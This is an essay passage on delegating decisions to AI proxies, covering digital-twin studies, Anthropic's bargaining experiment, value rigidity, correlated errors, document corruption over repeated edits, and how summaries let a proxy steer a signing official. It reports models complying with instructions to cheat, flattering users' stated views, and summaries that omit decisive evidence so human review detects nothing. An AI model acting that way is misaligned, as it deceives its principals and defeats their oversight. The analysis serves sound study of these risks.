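Suppose caseworkers overlooked a qualifying phrase in 5 of every 100 files, and the agency head would have decided those five differently if she had read them carefully. A proxy with perfect fidelity to her judgement would match the recorded decisions in 95 of every 100 files, while one that had learned to overlook the same phrases would match all 100. If the agency bought whichever proxy scored higher on past cases, it would get the one that repeats the caseworkers' mistakes.

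In a better test, the agency head would decide a sample of cases herself, with enough time to read the files and without seeing any earlier decisions. The agency could then compare her decisions with the proxy's. This would take hours of her time, so the agency would probably ask experienced caseworkers to stand in for her, and would have to assume that they judge as she does.

The test sample also needs enough of the cases that depend on careful reading. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 claims depend on a phrase like "on a good day". A proxy that ignores such phrases and gets everything else right has a fidelity of 98 per cent, although it is wrong in every case where careful reading mattered. A random test of 100 files would contain about two of these claims, and the agency could easily attribute two disagreements to chance. To find the problem, it would have to collect many such claims and report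 their results separately. A single percentage also gives a wrong late fee the same weight as a wrongly refused disability benefit.

### How well models imitate individual people

Researchers have studied *digital twins* much more closely than they have measured how well a proxy matches an official's judgement. A digital twin is a language model that is given a lot of information about one real person and answers questions as that person would. Market researchers and social scientists hope to use twins in place of survey respondents.

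*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did most to start this line of research. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The researchers put each transcript into a model's prompt and asked the model to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. Because people do not always repeat their own answers, the participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. In the early results, the model matched participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants matched their own. Simile, a start-up based on the work, raised $100 million in February 2026.

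Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, set a harder test for twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They recruited 1,784 of the same people across 19 new studies, on subjects from sharing misinformation to hiring by algorithm, and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes.

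Their accuracy measure gives credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. The measure is generous enough that random answers score 0.629. The researchers therefore also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether the twins reproduced the differences between people, such as who trusts an algorithm more than whom. They compared full twins with models that knew less:

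| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (language model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond what age, income, party and similar facts provided. They did improve the correlation, though it remained low. Accuracy and correlation can differ because twins can put people in the right order while getting the level wrong. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are each one point off, and so are twins that both answer 3, but only the first pair shows which person feels less in control.

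For a principal, the most important comparison is between the replica and the same model given no information about the person. An agency head might be impressed by a replica that scored 0.748 against her own answers, without realising that the model would have scored 0.734 without that information. If she delegated to the replica, she would be relying mostly on the underlying model and only slightly on her own judgement.

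The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins tended to be more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. On questions with correct answers, they were right more often than the people they modelled. Their answers were also more favourable to hiring by algorithm, so a sceptical manager's twin might approve a system that she would have rejected. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no variant raised the average correlation above 0.232.

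Two later results are better. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years. This is closer to an employer's or agency's position, because the data had been collected for other purposes. They tested 60 combinations of model, prompt format and amount of information on 183 questions that the twins had not seen. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, on a measure like the one Peng's team used, and the best correlation was 0.59. Twins did better when the prompt contained a person's raw past answers than when it contained a written summary of the person. This is some evidence against giving a model a written profile of a leader and asking it to act accordingly.

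The correlation is about three times what Peng's team found, but the German twins answered further questions from the same survey that had supplied their information, while the American twins were tested on entirely new studies. A proxy that handles next month's claims under an unchanged policy is more like the German twins, and one that handles a new kind of claim is more like the American ones.

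A recent model can match a person substantially better when it has rich information about them. The current version of Park and colleagues' study uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and measures the share of survey answers that match exactly. Always choosing the most common answer in the sample gets 59.3 per cent right, and a model that knows only a person's demographics gets 60.4 per cent. With both an interview and other survey answers, the model reaches 72.8 per cent. The participants themselves matched their earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. These twins also resembled their own person more than they resembled a generic model, unlike the twins that Peng's team tested.

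Adding interviews and surveys did not improve the twins' predictions in economic games, in which participants divided real money or chose whether to trust a stranger with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with only demographics. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, the problem is worse for a replica built from a chief executive's speeches, since he gives them with his reputation in mind.

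None of these tests involved deciding a case. An official has rules to follow and evidence to weigh, which should make her easier to predict than someone asked whether most people can be trusted. But a case can depend on a few words in a doctor's letter, and survey questions seldom depend on such small details, so her decision could also be harder to predict.

### Proxies that bargain for their owners

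Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested proxies that made binding decisions. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let the company's Claude AI models buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent and gave everyone a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers and bargained on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees or asking them to approve deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

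A Claude agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Anthropic found it "a bit uncanny" that Claude had modelled his preferences so accurately, though it said a human probably would not have bought it twice. The purchase matched his past choices perfectly, but he would have been unlikely to endorse it. The agent either did not have the information that he already owned the snowboard or did not take it into account.

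Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and did not tell participants until the end which run counted or how the runs differed. In the run that counted and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because Anthropic randomly assigned the models in these two runs, it could attribute differences in the results to the model with some confidence.

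People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Across items that sold at least twice, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each gap was about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku.

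The participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. Perhaps a few dollars were too little to care about. Even so, a principal who judges a proxy by whether its results seem fair could miss a difference that is plain when two proxies are compared on the same items.

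Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or on what they paid as buyers. Their items sold for about $6 more, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. The agents weren't ignoring instructions, since one participant asked for the style of a cowboy down on his luck and got it in every message. A principal could take this as a sign that the agent was also following her instructions on substance.

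The sample limits how much anyone can conclude. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the product, and they traded cheap things with colleagues. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. With so few people, a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance. Anthropic also used Claude to judge which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. It notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompt their agents affects performance.

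### Values that come with the model

Developers train commercial models to be honest, avoid harm and respect privacy, among other things. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park (2026) asked how far an organisation can move a model away from those values when the organisation has reasons to decide otherwise. Park works at the Bank for International Settlements and was not involved in the interview study.

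Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, a food producer finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and can either carry on and monitor it or halt production to find the source. Halting fits the values that developers train into models. Park posed each dilemma neutrally and then added pressure towards the other option by mentioning shareholders, a financial crisis or aggressive competitors. He put each version to each model 50 times and counted a reversal when the pressure changed the majority answer.

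For one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, he could compare versions from before and after this training. Pressure reversed the model's recommendation in 20 of 30 cases (66.7 per cent) before the training and in 5 of 57 (8.8 per cent) after it. A small GPT model reversed its recommendation in 15 of 60 cases and a small Claude model in 1 of 60. Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty.

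Park describes this rigidity mathematically. He supposes that training gives a model a limited "budget" for departing from its usual answers, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The *behavioural feasible set* is every pattern of answers within that budget. If a model normally chooses an option with probability p, it needs a budget of at least −½ ln[4p(1 − p)] to reach an even split. This minimum is 0.51 when p is 90 per cent, 1.61 at 99 per cent and 2.76 at 99.9 per cent, so moving a model to indecision takes a much larger budget from near-certainty than from a mild preference. Nobody can observe the budget directly, so the formula describes the rigidity without explaining it.

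The comparison between the two Llama versions probably overstates the effect. Before training, the model favoured the cautious option in only half the dilemmas, and on average by 58 to 42. A model so evenly split will change its majority answer easily, whether or not it has learned the reason for changing.

Park also concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but his experiment does not establish this. He deliberately kept the prompts simple, so they mentioned a crisis without stating the organisation's policy and telling the model to apply it. The models were also small, and larger ones may follow such policies more readily. An organisation may also prefer a system that does not trade safety for money when someone mentions shareholders.

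His other experiment is harder to dismiss, because it offered no safe answer. He asked both Llama versions to rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions, such as where to cut costs. Before training, the model put shareholders first in 69 per cent of answers. After training, that fell to 28 per cent, while customers rose from 8 to 42 per cent. The model was about as lopsided as before, but in a different direction. An agency head who writes "balance the interests of claimants and taxpayers" leaves the balance to a ranking like this, and a vendor's update could change it even if her instructions stayed the same.

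### What people ask for when they only set a goal

Vague instructions can also change what the principal asks for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) describes experiments in which people rolled a die in private ten times and reported the results. Each report earned one cent per point, so participants could earn more by lying. Of the 597 participants in the first study, some reported for themselves and others had to delegate the reports to a machine in one of three ways.

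About 95 per cent of people who reported their rolls themselves were honest. When people had to write a rule stating which number the machine should report for each roll, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. Of those who instead chose a set of example reports to train the machine on, about half did. Others set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. The results were very similar in a second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate.

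The researchers argue that a rule forces people to state the lie explicitly, while a dial lets them profit from it without telling the machine to lie. The 15 per cent figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, even the one next to it. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

The experiment may exaggerate what officials would do, because an agency head does not keep the money when a program refuses a claim. But she may have a savings target, and telling the program to "reduce overpayments" is the same kind of instruction as setting the dial. She could give it without deciding that doctors' qualifications should be ignored, and she might have been unwilling to write that as a rule.

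Plain-language instructions did not have the same effect. When 390 people wrote their own, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with rules, and they did not clearly request more cheating from machines than from humans. Human and machine agents differed much more in whether they complied. When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, although they were paid to comply, much as a caseworker might quietly stop applying an absurd rule. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overwhelmingly did as they were told.

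These models' obedience seems to contradict Park's finding that models rigidly held to honesty under pressure. However, Park tested later models, and he asked them to recommend one of two options instead of giving them an order. A model might well advise against a dishonest policy and still follow an instruction that implements it, so an agency would need to test both what a model recommends and what it does when instructed.

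Köbis and colleagues also added warnings to the models' instructions, which usually reduced the cheating without eliminating it. A strongly worded ban on the specific form of cheating, placed next to the user's request, worked best. It is also the hardest to use widely, because someone has to foresee each kind of misconduct and write a ban for it.

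## How errors add up over many decisions

An AI system that ignores every phrase like "on a good day" may still decide 98 per cent of disability claims as the agency head would have. Whether she can accept the other 2 per cent depends on how many claims the system decides, whether its mistakes share a cause, how many steps each claim goes through and what happens to wrong decisions afterwards. If her agency decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, it makes 2,000 wrong decisions a year.

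### Volume

The agency should expect 2,000 wrong decisions a year, or about eight every working day. Twenty caseworkers with the same error rate would make just as many, so this total alone is not a reason to reject the proxy.

But a proxy also makes each decision cheaper, so an agency may make more of them. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2026) observes that the low cost of AI agents can encourage people to delegate tasks that were not worth doing before. If the agency reassessed 100,000 claimants every month instead of once a year, it would make 1.2 million decisions a year. It could then halve its error rate to 1 per cent and truthfully report that accuracy had improved, but still make 12,000 wrong decisions a year, six times as many as before.

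### Correlation

The figure of 2,000 is an average, and the actual number will vary each year. If errors are independent, a mistake in one file does not change the chance of a mistake in another. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically differs from the average, is then about 44. The agency would then make between 1,900 and 2,100 wrong decisions in nearly every year.

A proxy's errors are often correlated, because one instruction or one model settles many cases. The variance of the yearly number of errors, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then

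n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of cases, p is the error rate and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between errors in any two cases. The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent errors. The bracket adds a contribution from every pair of cases, and 100,000 cases form about 5 billion pairs, so a slight tendency to go wrong together has a very large effect. If ρ is 0.05, the standard deviation rises from 44 to about 3,100.

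Even a correlation of 0.05 between errors means that if an auditor finds one wrong decision, the chance that another decision from the same year is also wrong rises from 2 per cent to about 7 per cent.

The number of errors cannot fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 3,100 around an average of 2,000 implies many years with fewer errors than average and a few with far more. For example, an agency that made about 960 wrong decisions a year in nine years out of ten and about 11,400 in the tenth would have roughly this average and standard deviation. An agency head who took office during the low-error years would see an error rate of about 1 per cent and could easily mistake it for the proxy's normal performance.

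Suppose a new rule affects 3 per cent of claims, or 3,000 a year. If twenty officials share the work equally, one who misreads the rule will get 150 claims wrong. If a single AI proxy decides every claim and misreads the rule, it will get all 3,000 wrong.

This can happen even if the proxy reads rules as well as the officials do. If the proxy and each official have the same one-in-twenty chance of misreading this rule, the expected number of wrongly decided files is 150 either way. If the officials err independently, the agency would rarely get more than 450 files wrong, because four or more officials would seldom make the same mistake. With the proxy, it would have a 19-in-20 chance of getting none wrong and a 1-in-20 chance of getting 3,000 wrong. An appeals office staffed for 150 extra cases could not handle 3,000, and the affected claimants would all have the same kind of problem.

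### Dividing the work between different models

The agency might try to reduce this risk by giving half its claims to a model from another company. That helps only if the two models make mistakes on different claims. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public rankings. On one ranking, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On the other ranking, they matched 42 per cent of the time, against about 13 per cent by chance.

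Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. An agency that bought the two best models from different companies might therefore get less protection against errors than it would expect.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because people and models both choose some wrong answers more often than others. If the answer key contained mistakes, accurate models would also appear to share errors when they were right. A benefits decision often has only two possible outcomes, so two models that both get a claim wrong must give the same answer. The agency would need to know how often both models get the same claim wrong, which the 60 per cent figure does not measure.

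In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to answer yes-or-no forecasting questions about 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research and was not measured on the same questions.

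Some of the 0.77 correlation would appear even if the models shared no misconceptions. Each error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, so a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered "30 per cent" to every question would have identical errors. This source of correlation matters less in benefits decisions, because a claimant's file usually contains the facts that should settle the claim. The 0.77 figure therefore does not apply directly to the agency.

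Shared errors matter most when an agency uses one model to check another. If each model were wrong on 2 per cent of claims and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 40 of the 100,000 claims. Comparing their outputs would expose the first model's other 1,960 errors. But if the correlation between their errors on the same claim were 0.5, both would be wrong on about 1,020 claims, and the comparison would miss more than half of the first model's errors.

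Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade others. The grading model overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was often larger for models from the grading model's own company. An agency that lets a model estimate its proxy's error rate should therefore compare that model's marks with answers people established independently.

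Correlated errors can also affect the same person at several organisations. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, up to 20 firms ranked real CVs for the same job and each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and careful recruiters would also have rejected them everywhere. But if the models misjudge an applicant for a shared reason, applying to another firm helps little.

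### Chains

A claim may pass through many steps before the claimant receives a decision. Programs scan the doctor's letters, extract facts, match them to criteria, calculate an amount and draft the reasons. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error and no later step corrects it, the chance that a 20-step claim contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. The agency would have errors in roughly 18,000 of its 100,000 claims. To reduce that to 2,000, it would have to cut the error rate at each step to about 0.1 per cent.

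The calculation can overstate the harm. A misspelt street name is an error but may not affect the claim. If later steps caught half of all errors, the share of cases with an uncorrected error would drop to about 10 per cent. Errors may also cluster in difficult cases, which would leave fewer cases with any error but some with several.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested a similar process, in which a model repeatedly edits documents. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, from accounting to crystallography. They started with real documents of several pages and also gave the models related but irrelevant files, as often happens in an office.

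Grading an edit normally requires someone to write out the correct result first. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each task with its reverse. In one example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. Perfect edits would restore the original, so any difference in content is damage. Each test consisted of ten round trips, or 20 edits.

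The researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each field to measure changes in meaning. A recipe loses a lot of its score if 200 grams of butter becomes 800, but nothing if it becomes 0.2 kilograms. They tested 19 models, including these six:

| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | Content preserved after 20 edits | Runs with at least one critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
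| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three best models lost about 25 per cent of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. A short test could be misleading, because GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after twenty.

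Most of the loss came in sudden drops, which these averages don't show. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points, and such failures account for about 80 per cent of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in 62 per cent of its runs. A manager who checked its first few edits would probably find them nearly perfect, and might stop checking before a critical failure occurred.

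The results can also be used to test the simple formula for chains. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5 per cent of first round trips. With ten independent attempts at that rate, 49 per cent of runs would have at least one failure, but the measured figure was 38 per cent. For GPT 5.4, the formula gives 78 per cent and the measured figure was 55 per cent. The failures probably cluster in documents or tasks that a model handles badly, so the formula overestimates how many documents have at least one failure.

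Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Alterations may be more dangerous for an agency. A caseworker who finds a doctor's letter missing can ask for another copy, but she has no reason to question a distance in the letter that was changed from "20 metres" to "200 metres".

Losses were greater in longer files. GPT 5.4 preserved 91 per cent of documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 60 per cent of documents ten times as long. It did slightly worse when the researchers gave it tools for reading and writing files and running code. In a longer test of 100 edits, its score fell below 60 per cent. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved without meaningful loss.

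After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The company describes the benchmark as a stress test that does not measure whether models complete tasks or satisfy users. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34 per cent. It also argues that the basic tools in the experiment do not represent commercial systems, which can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools.

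These are reasonable limits on the findings. No office splits and merges the same ledger ten times, and a damaged document does not always lead to a wrong decision. But the note includes no measurements of the commercial systems it describes, so an agency would have to test its own. It could use the round-trip method, which does not require anyone to prepare correct answers.

The 25 per cent figure is also for models from early 2026. Scores had risen from 14.7 per cent for GPT 4o to 71.5 per cent for GPT 5.4, with 16 months between the tested versions. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably lose less. Later benchmarks suggest that long and combined tasks are still difficult for models, but they use different tests and so cannot show how much DELEGATE-52 scores have changed. *DocOps* (2026) found that performance fell substantially as tasks required a model to keep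 track of more steps and preserve a document's structure. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight systems on edits in Microsoft Word, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to combine several edits in one document.

### Feedback

A wrong decision can also cause further wrong decisions. Suppose the agency retrains its proxy every year on the previous year's files, and each wrong decision in those files leads on average to half a wrong decision the next year. If the proxy makes 2,000 fresh errors each year, the yearly total rises from 2,000 to 3,000, then to 3,500, and eventually settles near 4,000. In general, if the fresh error rate is a and each error leads on average to k further errors a year later, the long-run rate is a/(1 − k). With a at 2 per cent and k at 0.9, it would reach 20 per cent. If k were 1 or more, the error rate would keep rising until somebody intervened.

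If the agency tested the proxy against past decisions, the inherited errors would count as correct. Only the 2,000 new errors would show up as disagreements, so the agency would keep reporting 98 per cent accuracy while the true figure fell to 96. Successful appeals would slow the growth in errors if the agency added the corrected decisions to the training files.

Errors can also spread without retraining. A caseworker may look up earlier refusals to decide how to treat a new claim, or a housing office may accept the disability decision as proof of whether someone needs an adapted flat. If 30 per cent of the 2,000 claimants whose cases were wrongly decided also applied for such a flat, the housing office could make 600 wrong decisions even if it read every disability decision correctly. A claimant who won his disability appeal might still have to persuade the housing office separately.

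There is little direct evidence on how strong such feedback is. Spiro looked for one version of it on Metaculus, the forecasting website that supplied his questions. He checked whether people's forecasts had moved towards the models' on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. They had, but he could explain the movement by people's forecasts becoming more accurate, and he found no statistically significant influence from the models beyond that.

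His study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence as small as the one he estimated. The website's combined human forecasts were also considerably more accurate than the models' forecasts, so these forecasters had little reason to copy a model. A caseworker with a long queue and a ready-made recommendation has more reason to follow it.

### Human officials as the baseline

None of this arithmetic shows that a proxy is worse than the officials it replaces. Officials make mistakes too, and they can differ widely on similar cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami's immigration court had an 88 per cent chance of success before one judge and a 5 per cent chance before another. The two judges did not hear identical claims, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. People also do not always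 answer the same question the same way twice, as the repeated survey by Park's team showed, although it asked mostly for opinions.

A single proxy could remove much of this variation, and for an applicant who would have drawn the harsher judge, that could matter more than anything else about the system. But the proxy could also treat every applicant as the harsher judge did. Consistency reduces *scatter*, the amount by which decisions on like cases differ, but it doesn't reduce *shared bias*, an error that pushes all the decisions in the same direction.

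Statisticians often combine bias and variance by averaging the squared errors, which gives the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose every claimant should receive $100 a week. The officials' awards average exactly $100 but have a standard deviation of $15, while the proxy always awards $90. The average squared error is 225 for the officials and 100 for the proxy, so the proxy is better by this measure. Yet the officials' overpayments and underpayments cancel out in the agency's total spending, while the proxy underpays 100,000 people by a total of $1 million a week.

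An agency head might reasonably prefer the proxy here, since the officials leave some claimants much further below $100 than the proxy does. Once she discovered the proxy's bias, she could also correct it exactly by adding $10 to each of its awards. To reduce the scatter in the officials' awards, she would have to retrain twenty people and keep checking that they applied the same standard.

The misread rule would also be easier to correct than independent slips by tired officials. If the proxy ignored "on a good day" in every letter, the agency could search its files for similar phrases, decide those claims again and change one instruction. An engineer could also run the same file with and without the phrase to see whether it affects the result. The officials' slips have no common feature to search for, so somebody would have to reread all 100,000 files to find them all.

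Someone has to suspect an error before it can be corrected. If one official in twenty misreads a benefit rule, she refuses claims that her colleagues would allow, and a supervisor who compares their refusal rates may notice. Two neighbours with the same illness may also find out that only one of them receives the benefit. If an AI system refuses everyone with that illness, these comparisons reveal no difference. Even a supervisor who looked at some of the affected files would recognise the error only by checking the doctors' letters.

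Officials' errors are not independent either. If a training course explained the rule wrongly, all twenty might misread it and decide the same 3,000 files wrongly. Their advantage is that any one of them might realize from an odd case that the course was wrong. Spinellis, who thinks much of the resistance to AI delegation is a moral panic, concedes that an AI agent is often less likely to object than a conscientious employee.

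He also points out that delegating to people has ended in disaster. Barings, a British bank more than two centuries old, collapsed in 1995 after a trader, Nick Leeson, hid his losses. Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office that processed the trades, so he controlled the records that should have exposed him. An agency that uses one model both to decide claims and to check them has a similar weakness, even without any intent to conceal, because a mistake in the decision is likely to recur in the check.

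The argument that the proxy is easier to correct also depends on its errors being consistent. A coded rule makes the same mistake whenever the same facts come up, but a language model's errors are less consistent. In the DELEGATE-52 tests, models edited documents almost perfectly in some rounds and badly damaged them in others. If such an error changed "20 metres" to "200 metres" in one man's file, the agency could fix his claim, but it would have no phrase to search for to find similar errors in other people's files.

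## How a proxy shapes what its principal sees

An agency head who worried about such errors could insist on approving every decision herself. She would not have time to read the files, so she would probably ask the proxy to summarize them. She would then look at every case and sign every letter, but the proxy could still determine most outcomes through what it put in the summaries.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

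*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A company's top executives, for example, have formal authority over its divisions but often rubber-stamp the projects that the divisions propose.

In their model, a principal and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates them. The best project for the principal is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where 0 < α ≤ 1 and α is higher when their interests agree more closely. Each can spend effort to learn the value of every project, and she succeeds with probability E and he with probability e.

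If she is informed, she picks her best project and gets B. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal, because some projects would be disastrous and she cannot tell which. Her expected payoff is

E B + (1 − E) e α B − the cost of her effort.

Knowing the answer is worth B to the principal and relying on the proxy is worth αeB, so she gains (1 − αe)B by being informed. She investigates until the burden of increasing E further would exceed the gain. If she is overloaded, each increase is more burdensome, so she investigates less and the proxy gains real authority.

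A more capable subordinate also gains real authority. Suppose B is 100 and α is 0.9. If the subordinate finds his favourite project 60 per cent of the time, his principal gains 46 from being informed herself. If he finds it 95 per cent of the time, she gains only 14.5. An agency head who replaces a slow aide with thorough software therefore has less than a third as much reason to look for herself, and it would be sensible for her to look less.

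Aghion and Tirole found that a principal's inattention has one benefit, because subordinates work harder when they expect her to follow their proposals. Programs process a file the same way whether or not anyone follows their advice, so she would lose that benefit if a program replaced her subordinates.

The model also assumes that the principal knows α. With an AI proxy she has to estimate it, which she can do only by deciding some cases independently. In the model, she also learns the truth about every project if her investigation succeeds. If she only reads the proxy's papers more closely, she makes the effort but may be no better informed.

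### From the file to the signature

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares the officials who prepared papers for China's emperors with AI systems that sit between decision-makers and the written record. These systems can influence a decision at every stage of its preparation.

A typical retrieval system converts each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. It does the same with the question and passes only the closest matches to a language model. If the question is "how far can the claimant walk?", a note about how she felt the next day may not be close enough to reach the model.

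The order in which papers arrive matters too. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried urgent military messages gained the power to put some reports ahead of others. Niu points out that if a report of famine reached the emperor after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect that decision, even if nobody had falsified anything.

Summaries require judgement about what is important. *Does the human still make the decision?*, by the pseudonymous government developer benjosaur, gives the example of software that sorts public responses to a consultation into themes. Ministers still choose the policy, but the themes influence which policies seem reasonable. The principal's own wording can also distort a summary. Niu cites research showing that language models tend to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong, so a minister who asks whether her favoured plan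 will work may get a one-sided brief.

A list of options can rule out an outcome by omitting it. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses software that recommends whether to detain people, and the agency changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) cites an estimate that this halved the number of releases. The agency made that change deliberately, but an AI system that drafts three options for a minister can leave out a fourth without anyone deciding to exclude it.

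Drafts have a similar effect because they are easier to approve than to replace. After the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380, secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document that reached the emperor. He could approve a reply with a stroke of red ink, but to reject one he had to work out his own. According to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever they proposed. If a proxy also writes the reasons for a decision, it chooses which facts a court will later read.

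### One page from four hundred

Suppose a woman with a back injury applies for a disability benefit and her file runs to 400 pages. She walked 200 metres in a test, but a physiotherapist noted on page 212 that she spent the next two days in bed. The agency counts only what a claimant can do repeatedly, so this note should decide the claim in her favour. The proxy reduces the file to one page and recommends refusal. Its summary lists her diagnosis, her medication and the 200-metre walk, with a reference for each, but leaves out the physiotherapist's note.

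The agency head reads the page twice and confirms that every reference is accurate. The recommendation follows from the facts in front of her, so she signs. Her checks correctly showed that the page was true, but they did not test anything else.

Suppose a second woman's file is identical, except that page 212 records that she felt fine the next day. The proxy could produce the same summary for her. The first woman should receive the benefit and the second should not, but a reviewer who sees only the summary and the passages it cites has no basis for treating them differently. If two files with the same summary require different decisions, a reviewer can't tell them apart from the summary, however carefully they read it.

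An experienced official might notice that the summary contains nothing about how the claimant felt after the walk. But she could not tell whether the file lacked this information or the proxy had left it out. A one-page summary has to omit nearly all of a 400-page file, so a gap is not a sign of error. If she opened 20 pages at random, she would have a 5 per cent chance of finding the note. She could ask a second model to check the summary, but models tend to make the same errors, so it might overlook the note too.

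The agency could truthfully report a *review rate* of 100 per cent, meaning that a person examined every decision. Its *detection rate*, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers recognise as wrong, could still be zero for omissions like this one. The agency head had no other evidence that the machine's output was wrong, so accepting it was not automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence that it is wrong.

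### Software that orders an examiner's reasoning

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has long used software to structure disability decisions. Its Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) leads an examiner through a claim and produces the official explanation of the result. eCAT does not decide claims and is much simpler than a language model.

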